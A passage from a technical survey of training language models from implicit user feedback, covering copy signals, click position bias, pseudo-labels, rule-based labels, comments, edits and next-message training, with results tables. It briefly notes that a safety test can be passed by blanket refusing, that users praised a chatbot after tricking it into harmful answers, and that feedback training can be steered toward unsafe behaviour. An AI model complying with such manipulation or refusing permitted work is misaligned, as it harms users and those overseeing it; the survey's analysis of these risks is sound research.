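| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
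| Positive-unlabelled learning (one version) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues say propensity weighting performed poorly because it was designed for explicit ratings, and the version in this test still treated a lack of feedback as dislike.

They also trained policies with reward models fitted to the safety dataset. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests, an LLM judge rated 93% of responses safe with ImplicitRM and 84% when missing feedback was counted as dislike. A policy can pass this test just by refusing, so the result doesn't show whether it stayed helpful.

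The simulation is easier than the problem that motivated the method. The researchers made the chance of acting depend on whether the answer was liked, not on the kind of prompt, and then hid copies at random. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of being copied, as standard positive-unlabelled learning assumes. ImplicitRM still beat methods designed for that case, but this test doesn't show whether it would rank advice above code. The researchers also varied the share of liked answers that users copied from 10% to 90%, which doesn't reach the 2% for advice in the example. At 90%, treating silence as dislike did nearly as well as ImplicitRM.

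### What silence can't reveal

Copies alone determine only the product $a\,t$. A copy rate of 20% could mean that users like every answer and copy a fifth of them, or that they like only a fifth and copy all of those. Without further assumptions, users might like anywhere from 20% to 100% of the code and from 1.6% to 100% of the advice. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so no amount of copying data can show which is better.

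EM can't resolve this. Suppose the current estimates of $a$ and $t$ multiply to the copy rate. The next estimate of $a$ is the share of answers that users copied plus the estimated share that they liked but didn't copy, or $at + a(1-t)$, which equals $a$. EM therefore stops at any pair of values with the right product, and the starting guess determines which pair it reaches. Swapping the two values also leaves the fit unchanged, so a network meant to predict liking could end up predicting copying habits.

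Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If $t$ depends only on the kind of prompt, we can use copy rates to rank answers correctly within each kind, but not to compare advice with code. If there is also a type of answer that everyone likes, its copy rate equals $t$, and dividing the other copy rates by it gives the missing scale.

Asking users directly is more reliable. If a developer asked 100 randomly chosen users whether they liked the advice and all of them answered, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, compared with 20 from the copies of 1,000 answers. If some users ignored the question, the original problem would return on a smaller scale.

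A more cautious approach is to leave unclear cases out. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM reads the user's reaction and scores the answer 100, 80, 20 or 0, or returns "null" if the reaction is unclear. This avoids treating an unclear reaction as a dislike, but the model then learns only from people who make their reactions clear.

### Clicks on the first option

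Position also biases clicks when an app lists several options. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, worked on a ByteDance assistant that suggests three questions, and found that users click the first more often because of its position. A developer who treats the clicked suggestion as the winner and the other two as losers would therefore partly reward suggestions for coming first.

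Yin and colleagues keep only the clicks on the second and third suggestions and treat a suggestion higher up the list as the loser. This makes some sense, because someone who clicks the second suggestion has probably read the first and passed over it. But it can introduce the opposite bias, toward suggestions that usually appear lower in the list. Suppose suggestions A and B are equally good, users click whichever comes first 60% of the time, and A comes first in nine lists out of ten. If every click counts, A wins 58% of the comparisons. After the filter, B wins 90% of them, because nearly all the remaining clicks come from lists where B was second. If A and B came first equally often, they would tie with or without the filter, so shuffling the order is the safer remedy.

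The company's full system also used a reward model that represents each suggestion's value as a bell curve to allow for random clicking, along with several other rewards. In a live test, the full system raised the click-through rate by 34% relative to the earlier system. The test didn't isolate the filter's effect. The system was also designed to maximise clicks, so users may have found the suggestions more useful or merely more tempting.

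### Letting the model guess the missing labels

A developer with a few comparisons and many unlabelled outputs can use the model to label the rest. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, do this with a reward threshold. Their reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, times a constant. During training, they estimate the distribution of this reward among winning outputs and among losing ones, then choose the threshold $\hat\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest outputs. An unpaired output with a reward above the threshold becomes a pseudo-winner, with loss $-\log\sigma(r-\hat\delta)$, and one with a reward below it becomes a pseudo-loser, with loss $-\log\sigma(\hat\delta-r)$. This resembles BCO's loss, except that the labels come from the model instead of people.

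Early in training, all the weight is on the human-labelled pairs, so the model can learn from them before it starts guessing. Their weight then decays towards their share of the data, about 3% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating all winners from all losers exists with high probability if the two groups' average rewards are far enough apart. The gap their formula requires is very large, about nine standard deviations for 611 pairs and a 95% guarantee if both groups vary equally. In practice the groups overlap, so the threshold will misclassify some answers. Comparisons also show only which answer to a given prompt is better, but a single threshold for all prompts needs an absolute scale. The method takes that scale from log-probabilities, so it might accept a poor answer in predictable words and reject a good but unusual one.

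The loss also reinforces weak guesses. It pushes an output just above the threshold up by about one half and an output just below it down by the same amount, even though their rewards are nearly equal. The push weakens as the reward moves away from the threshold in the guessed direction. Lee and colleagues describe the push as strongest for outputs far from the threshold, but their gradient formula implies the opposite.

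In the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired answers from another dataset. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs alone | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Best earlier method tested | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO on the pairs, plus fine-tuning on the unpaired answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
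| Semi-supervised method | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Imitating every unpaired answer, good or bad, gave DPO almost all of the gain that Lee and colleagues credit to the preference signals their method extracts from unpaired data. Their method's pseudo-labels added 0.2 points with 611 pairs and 0.5 with 6,113. On Llama 3 with 611 pairs, it did no better than the best earlier method.

In a toy experiment, the guesses became unnecessary once there were enough labelled pairs. A small model had to learn that the shortest word in a list is better than the longest, using 1,000 unpaired examples and a varying number of labelled pairs. With 100 pairs, the semi-supervised method was right 96% of the time and DPO 85%. With 1,000 pairs, both were right about 98% of the time. In another run with only ten pairs, half of them with swapped labels, the semi-supervised method still scored 76%. These labels carry no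 information about which word is better, so some of that accuracy must come from elsewhere, perhaps the model's existing preference for common words or luck.

### Labels from simple rules

Written rules can also supply missing labels. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) applied data programming to comparisons. Each rule chooses one of two responses or abstains. Some rules favour responses that are longer, harder to read, more positive in tone or less varied in vocabulary, or that contain more numbers. Others check for certain phrases or, in one dataset, offensive words. A label model combines the rules' choices into a probability for each pair. The researchers then added the most confident of these labels to a small set of original labels and trained a reward model on both.

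The gains depended on how many original labels there were and how accurate the rules were:

| Dataset | Original labels | F1 without rules | Best F1 with rules | Rule-labelled pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | no gain | – |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 1,890 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 16,522 |

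These are the best scores from several mixtures of original and rule-made labels, and picking the best inflates the small gains. The large gain on MT-Bench is also uncertain, because its test set has only 386 examples.

In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the better response, the combined rules agreed with them only 53% of the time. If the errors were random, about 280 such labels would hold as much information as one perfect label. Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest that rules work better when an AI made the original choices, as in UltraFeedback, where the rules matched GPT-4's choices 57% of the time. But the largest gain came on MT-Bench, where the rules matched people's choices 68% of the time, so the accuracy of the rules seems to matter more than who made the original choices.

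Adding too many rule-made labels made the reward model worse. With 2,419 original UltraFeedback labels, adding up to about 5,500 rule-labelled pairs helped, but adding 21,242 lowered F1 to 59.3, two points below training on the original labels alone. The label model was least sure about the later additions. Their errors were also systematic, because the rules use only surface features of a response. When a user asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the response "What year?" to "1867".

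## What can be learned from comments, edits and replies?

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer. A comment can also explain what was wrong with it and how to put it right. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, estimated how much each part is worth. They had an LLM plant an error in good answers to technical questions, for example by dropping the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the flawed answers, with comments of varying detail:

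| Comment | Larger model fixed the error | Smaller model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the benefit came from being told that there was an error, which a thumbs-down would also convey. The models revised answers without any training, so the table shows how much a comment helps with the answer it refers to, but not whether a trained model would do better on new prompts.

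Comments are also harder to interpret than ratings. If a tenant follows up with "What if my landlord refuses?", the answer may have interested her or left out something she needed. Many complaints concern only one person's needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. They had an LLM sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

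A developer could have an LLM turn each comment into a score and then use the methods for ratings. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that this throws away most of the content. For example, a comment that an answer is correct but repetitive and a comment that an answer is compact but full of typos could both become a score of 0.8.

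### Revise, select and imitate

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) introduced imitation learning from language feedback, which uses comments to produce better training examples. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she may sublet, and a rater comments that the answer should mention the landlord's written consent. The model reads the prompt, its answer and the comment, and writes several revisions. An LLM picks the revision that best follows the comment. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce that revision from the prompt alone, so that next time it mentions consent without a reminder.

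Scheurer and colleagues derive the method as a form of EM over outputs. The M-step is again fine-tuning on outputs drawn from a distribution $q$. The comment comes into the E-step, written here for a fixed prompt:

$$q(y) \propto \sum_{y_0,\,f} \pi(y_0)\;p(f\mid y_0)\;\pi(y\mid y_0,f)\;e^{R(y_0,f,y)/\tau}.$$

From left to right, the policy writes a first output $y_0$, a rater writes the comment $f$, and the model writes a revision $y$ after reading both. The score $R$ is the probability that an LLM answers "yes" when asked whether the revision follows the comment, so it favours revisions that do. Keeping only the best of several revisions approximates a draw from $q$ with temperature $\tau$ close to zero.

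EM methods that filter a policy's outputs can choose only among answers the policy already writes. Comments relax this limit, because a model that has read a comment may write an answer it would almost never have written without it. However, an exact E-step would weight the policy's own outputs by their approval rates, while learning from comments uses revised answers instead, so EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls doesn't carry over. Scheurer and colleagues argue less formally that the revisions will be better than the first attempts, provided the comments are informative.

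These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from GPT-3. Only its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, could follow comments at all reliably. When told to remove particular words from a sentence, it produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters. The smaller model in the table above has 8 billion parameters, which shows how much models of that size have improved.

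In the main experiment, annotators commented on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. People then compared the trained models' summaries with ones that the annotators had written:

| Training | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original model's summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, then picking the best of 64 outputs with a reward model | 50.8% |

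The 2.4-point advantage of revisions over human summaries is no larger than its standard error. The last figure comes from a separate evaluation, and the reward model used for it was trained on comparisons, so comments and comparisons seem to provide different information.

The comments account for only part of the gain. People preferred the model's revision to its first summary 59% of the time when it revised without a comment, 64% with a comment, and 69% when an LLM also picked the best of five revisions. Annotators took three minutes on average to write a comment, about three times as long as they took to make a comparison and nearly as long as they took to write an ideal summary.

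### Asking for the answer that would draw praise

Luo and colleagues skip the revision and train on the original output together with whatever comment it drew. Their feedback-conditional policy maximises the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, f)$$

over recorded prompts $x$, outputs $y$ and comments $f$. In practice, the developer places the comment before the prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce the output that drew it. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a comment is positive, negative or mixed. Once training is over, the developer puts praise in the comment's place, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn it.

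With unlimited data, the trained policy would be

$$\pi(y\mid x,f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y')}.$$

Suppose the tenant asks whether she may sublet. The reference model gives a direct answer 40% of the time and defines subletting 60% of the time. Users reply "exactly what I needed" to 40% of the direct answers and 5% of the definitions. Given that reply, the probability of a direct answer is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.03), or about 0.84. This is the same calculation as an E-step over outputs, except that it conditions on a particular comment instead of approval. The resulting distribution is also the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective with $\log p(f\mid x,y)$ as the reward and $\beta=1$.

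The formula holds only for comments that occur in the data. If the reference model rarely writes an excellent answer, excellent reviews will be rare too, and the trained model has to combine what it learned from mixed ones. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean although it has seen bananas and surfing only separately. The hope is that language models generalise in the same way, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

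An online stage reduces the dependence on old data. The model writes answers with praise in its prompt, raters comment on them, and the model trains on those comments. If an answer meant to earn praise draws a complaint, the model learns to associate that answer with the complaint. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments their method matched or beat both filtering followed by fine-tuning and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses numerical rewards.

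### Learning from edits

If the tenant rewrites an answer before sending it to her flatmate, the developer gets a comparison without asking for one. DPO can train on the pair, with her version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The two texts often start with the same words. The probabilities of those words cancel in the DPO loss, so training acts on the text from her first change onward.

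Treating every edit as an improvement can still teach the model the wrong lesson. The tenant may add her address, which the model couldn't have known, and training on that version would teach it to make up addresses. She may cut a warning because her flatmate has already heard it. If she changes nothing, the answer may have been good, or she may have found it too much trouble to fix.

PRELUDE, a framework that Gao, Taymanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers the unstated reason for a user's edit. An LLM compares the model's output with the user's edited version and writes a short description of what the user seems to want, such as "plain words, no citations". The system stores this description with the text the user was working on. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks, combines them and adds the result to the prompt, leaving the model's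 parameters unchanged. The researchers measured success by how few changes the user made to the output. They tested the method on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the users.

Users can read and correct a written description of their preferences, but one edit usually fits several descriptions. If the tenant replaces a long sentence full of legal terms with a short plain one, she may dislike length, jargon or both. PRELUDE's algorithm picks one description per edit, whereas EM would keep a probability for each possible description. PROSE (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) addresses this ambiguity by checking a proposed description against several samples of the same person's writing and refining it.

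### Training on the user's next message

Most users neither comment formally nor edit, but many send another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on that message directly. They show the model the original prompt again together with the user's later message $f$, and instruct it to use the message as a guide. They don't generate a new answer. Instead, they calculate how the message changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the old one:

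$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,f,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. Training makes a token more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model says "yes" and adds a sentence, and the user complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the added words, so their $A_i$ values are negative and training makes them less likely. If the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question, the $A_i$ values are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

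*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge model that separates the verdict in a message from its advice. The system is designed for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The judge reads each answer and the message that follows, then votes several times, each time giving $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. The majority vote becomes the reward for the whole answer. If the judge finds a useful correction in the message, it also writes a short hint $h$.

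The system then adds the hint to the prompt and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens that the model considered most likely at each position. For a token $t$, the training signal is

$$A_t = w_t\,\operatorname{clip}\!\big(\log\pi(t\mid x,h)-\log\pi(t\mid x),\,-C,\,C\big),$$

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. The weight $w_t$ is the token's original share of probability among the candidates, and clipping limits the difference to between $-C$ and $C$. The total loss adds this guidance to an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss based on the reward. Nearly every message yields a verdict, but only some contain advice.

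The judge can propose several hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the model's list of most likely tokens. This keeps training stable, but it may also pass over hints that would lead to a very different answer. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, training on rewards alone took 15.8 sessions to satisfy the users, adding randomly chosen hints took 16.1, and adding the selected hints took about 12.5.

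The users in these tests were LLMs playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, the assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in their opening message. The table shows the average number of sessions before a 4-billion-parameter model answered three opening messages in a row as the user liked:

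| Method | One model for all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a similar system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining rewards and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. But with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than keeping notes. Training had an advantage only when the users shared a model, perhaps partly because that model also learned from the other two users' sessions. The preferences were also simple. For example, grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long. Real users want things that are harder to check, and they don't always react consistently with their preferences.

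### Tracing "that's not what I asked"

Suppose the chatbot answers the tenant's question with a definition of subletting, and she replies, "That's not what I asked." A feedback-conditional policy and OpenClaw-RL both add text derived from her reply to the model's prompt, but they use it in opposite ways.

The feedback-conditional policy treats the reply as a description of what happened. Training puts the complaint before her question and makes the definition more likely in that context. If users make this complaint after 30% of definitions and 2% of direct answers, the definition's probability given the complaint is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.008), or 0.96. The model learns which answer draws the complaint, and the developer avoids that answer by putting praise before the question instead. This example alone doesn't teach the model to answer directly. It also needs examples in which direct answers earned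 praise, or enough understanding of language to infer that praise calls for the opposite kind of answer.

OpenClaw-RL uses the reply for training. If the judge votes $-1$, $-1$ and $0$, the reward is $-1$, which makes the whole definition less likely, including any accurate and useful sentences. The judge must then decide whether the reply contains a correction. Strictly, it doesn't, because the tenant never says what she did ask, so a cautious judge would write no hint. A less cautious one could reread her question and write, "Say whether she may sublet, and don't define the term."

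The four most likely candidates for the first word of the answer might be "Subletting" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with 0.2, and two others with 0.1 each. After the hint, "Subletting" falls to 0.05 and "Yes" rises to 0.6. The differences in log-probability are $-2.48$ and $1.10$, which clipping at $C=1$ reduces to $-1$ and $1$. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives signals of $-0.6$ for "Subletting" and $+0.2$ for "Yes". These signals teach the model to start with "Yes", an answer it never tried, which a reward of $-1$ couldn't have done.

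The extra information comes from the judge's interpretation of the tenant's question. If she had been asking about her parking space, the hint would be wrong, and training would follow it just as closely.

### What if nobody knows what the reply means?

These methods rely on an LLM that can already interpret complaints. Interaction-grounded learning, which Xie, Langford and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not assume this ability. The learner sees a situation, takes an action and receives a reaction, but is never told which reactions are good. The reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, is hidden, so the learner has to work out what the reactions mean while it learns to act.

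This is impossible without assumptions, since any reaction could mean anything. The main assumption is that the reaction depends only on whether the action succeeded. Let $R(x,y)$ be the probability that output $y$ succeeds for prompt $x$, and let $g$ and $b$ be the probabilities of a particular reaction after success and after failure. Then

$$P(\text{reaction}\mid x,y) = b + (g-b)\,R(x,y).$$

The frequency of the reaction therefore changes linearly with the success rate. $g$ and $b$ must also differ, or the reaction would carry no information about success. Finally, as in a Dawid-Skene model, the learner needs a way to tell which hidden value means success. A policy known to do badly, such as one that answers at random, can settle this.

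Suppose users speak an unknown language and say "zib" after 70% of A's answers, 40% of B's and 20% of random text. Random text succeeds least often, so "zib" must be a good sign, and A is better than B. Let $g$ and $b$ be the frequencies of "zib" after successes and failures. All three observed frequencies lie between $b$ and $g$, so $g-b$ is between 0.5 and 1, and A's success rate is between 30 and 60 percentage points higher than B's.

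Ordinary replies break the main assumption because people mention the subject. "Make it vegan" is a complaint about a recipe and makes no sense after a question about leases. A 2022 sequel by Xie, Saran and colleagues allows the reaction to depend on the action as well as on success, but still not on the situation. Even hearts depend on the situation, since users leave more of them in companionship chats however good the answers are. The model also assumes one hidden standard of success, so it can't account for users with different tastes. For written replies, developers are better off using an LLM's knowledge of language, though that knowledge is unreliable too.

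### How often do replies contain feedback?

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of all messages, users tried again with feedback, and in 1.3% they expressed praise. Leaving out opening requests, which can't contain feedback, the two kinds together make up about 38% of the remaining messages. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were new attempts with feedback.

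*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports higher figures from hand labelling. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and in 43 of 74 conversations from LMSYS, a dataset collected on Chatbot Arena. These samples are small, and the definitions of feedback differ. Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as a new one, whereas rephrasing counts as a sign of dissatisfaction in the hand-labelling scheme. Under either definition, written feedback is far more common than hearts, which appeared on 0.1% of Meta's chatbot messages.

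Feedback is difficult to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in these conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Its reported accuracy was 55% for sorting messages into praise, complaint and neither, but 42% for the easier task of deciding whether a message contained any feedback. That can't happen if both figures score the same predictions, so they are only a rough guide. People agreed with one another much better, with a kappa of 0.70 on the easier task. GPT-4o-mini is now old, and a newer model might do better.

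Praise is a doubtful signal even when the detector finds it. In the LMSYS conversations, the prompts that led to praised answers were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to trick the chatbot into giving harmful answers and praised it when it complied.

### Does training on real replies help?

The researchers behind *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the prompt alone or with the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. For comparison, they trained the models with KTO on the original answers, using only whether the user had praised or complained. The table gives the scores with WildChat data:

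| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers from the prompt alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Most of the overall improvement came from copying a stronger model and would have happened without any feedback.

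Jin and colleagues got better results by having the model revise its own answers, then training it with DPO on pairs of original and revised answers. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons, one trained on rewrites made without the users' comments won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites made with the comments won 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, which involves no particular user, the comments made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). This fits the idea that much of what users write in replies is about their own needs.

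These gains depended on using a reward model to filter out low-quality data, including revisions that scored below the original. Without that filter, the improvement on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The data were also partly artificial, because Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's. As a result, a comment may not always fit the answer before it.

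Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs no such filter, but its gains are small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding, and knowledge. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and the score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

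Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underrate feedback because LLM judges miss the improvements. On real complaints, their larger model resolved the user's problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. Yet a judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint tended to choose the one written without it. Even when only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

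An earlier result, from the LMSYS data in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, partly supports them. A reward model preferred the answer that used the user's complaint only 19% of the time when it was given the original request alone, but 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Hiding the complaint therefore explains most of the apparent disadvantage of using feedback, though revealing it only made the two answers roughly even.

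The evidence from real conversations is also weakened by its reliance on another LLM to judge whether each revision had resolved the complaint. The LLM's verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Real complaints often don't say what a correct answer would be, so neither the model nor the judge can reliably check whether a revision is correct.

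## How do these methods compare with preference-based training?

Suppose two raters agree that one answer about subletting is good and another is poor, but one rater is strict and the other lenient. On a five-point scale, the strict rater would give the good answer 3 and the poor one 2, while the lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. If the strict rater sees only the good answer and the lenient rater sees only the poor one, the poor answer gets the higher rating, 4 to 3. If both raters compare the two answers, both choose the good one.

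Comparing two answers cancels out anything a rater adds to every score, but it also removes information about how good the answers are overall. A rater who thinks both answers are useless still has to pick one, and DPO will then make that answer more likely relative to the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators mark that neither response was valid. Two low ratings would have recorded that judgment, but a loss on comparisons cannot use it, and they left it out of the training data.

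### How many thumbs make a comparison?

Two separate verdicts can do the work of a comparison if they come from the same person. Suppose rater $j$ approves an output $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-c_j)$, where $c_j$ is the rater's strictness. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that this rater approves each of two answers to one prompt. If the rater approves exactly one of them, the probability that it is the first is

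$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the person's strictness has cancelled out. A thumbs-up on one answer and a thumbs-down on the other therefore give the developer as much information about the ranking as the same person's choice between the two.

A forced choice between two answers always gives a usable comparison, but separate verdicts often don't, because the rater may approve both answers or reject both. If the answers have rewards of 1 and 0, a rater with a strictness of 0.5 approves exactly one of them 53% of the time. A rater with a strictness of 2, who rejects most things, does so 32% of the time.

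Chatbots usually show one answer per prompt, so thumbs ratings of two answers to the same prompt seldom come from the same person. Differences in raters' strictness therefore stay in the data. The developer has to estimate each rater's strictness from their other ratings, or hope that strict and lenient users see answers of similar quality.

### Are people more consistent when they compare?

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found that people rated machine translations about as reliably as they compared them, though researchers often assume that comparisons are easier and more reliable. Sixteen students rated 800 German-to-English translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between them in pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for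 chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28, but comparisons can't be corrected for individual habits in this way.

The students agreed with their own earlier judgments somewhat more when comparing translations than when rating them (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few students the difference could be chance. They also found comparing slightly easier. Even so, a reward model trained on the standardised ratings tracked translation quality better than one trained on the comparisons.

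*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives a wider gap, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures match Kreutzer and colleagues' results after they removed the less self-consistent raters. This left eight of the sixteen raters in one group and five of the fourteen in the other, so the gap partly reflects the filtering.

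Filtering also makes agreement on comparisons look higher in other datasets. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators' raw choices had a weighted kappa of 0.49. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs on which the annotators still disagreed or had no overall preference. Kappa rose to 0.88, but removing disagreements in this way was bound to raise it.

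Comparisons seem to pick up finer differences than scores do. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

### What does a fair test hold equal?

A fair comparison of two kinds of feedback needs the same prompts, outputs, base model and judge for both. It also needs equal numbers of labels, rater time and tuning effort, which are harder to arrange.

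Label counts are hard to compare because the formats differ. A researcher who splits 1,000 comparisons into 1,000 "good" answers and 1,000 "bad" ones has 2,000 unpaired labels from 1,000 human decisions. Annotation time is the better measure of effort. Comparing requires reading two answers, and Scheurer and colleagues found that writing a comment takes even longer.

Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) added an adjustable coefficient to a method called ASFT, and tuning that coefficient raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 percentage points. After they tuned all eight methods they compared, the best and worst were 5.4 points apart on that task. A team that tunes its own method carefully but runs the others on default settings could easily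 report a large improvement that comes from tuning rather than the method.

Some existing tests collect both ratings and comparisons of the same outputs, but don't equalize the time raters spend on each. The others split existing comparisons into unpaired labels of good or bad. Every method then learns from the same human decisions, so the human effort is equal, but the raters only compared the answers and didn't judge whether each one was good or bad.

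The results for RE-PO, PMPO and ImplicitRM, three of the EM-based methods, come from their developers. Most independent evidence concerns ratings and unpaired labels.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators rate two responses to each prompt and then choose between them, which gave about 7,100 usable pairs. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and searching for good settings for each loss. RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, gave these overall scores:

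| Training data and loss | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The annotators had recorded whether a response was slightly better, better or much better. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 to match these labels closed most of the gap, so plain Bradley-Terry had scored lower mainly because it ignored part of its data. The remaining gap was 0.3 points. Combining the two formats worked better than using either one alone.

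This design avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters because the same people scored both responses. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from different people would probably do worse. The ratings may also have influenced the comparisons, since the annotators had just scored both responses when they chose between them.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the test with many base models. Training on ratings worked much better overall than training on comparisons, but the difference was much smaller with the stronger models. The comparison data left out responses that annotators couldn't tell apart, which may explain part of the difference.

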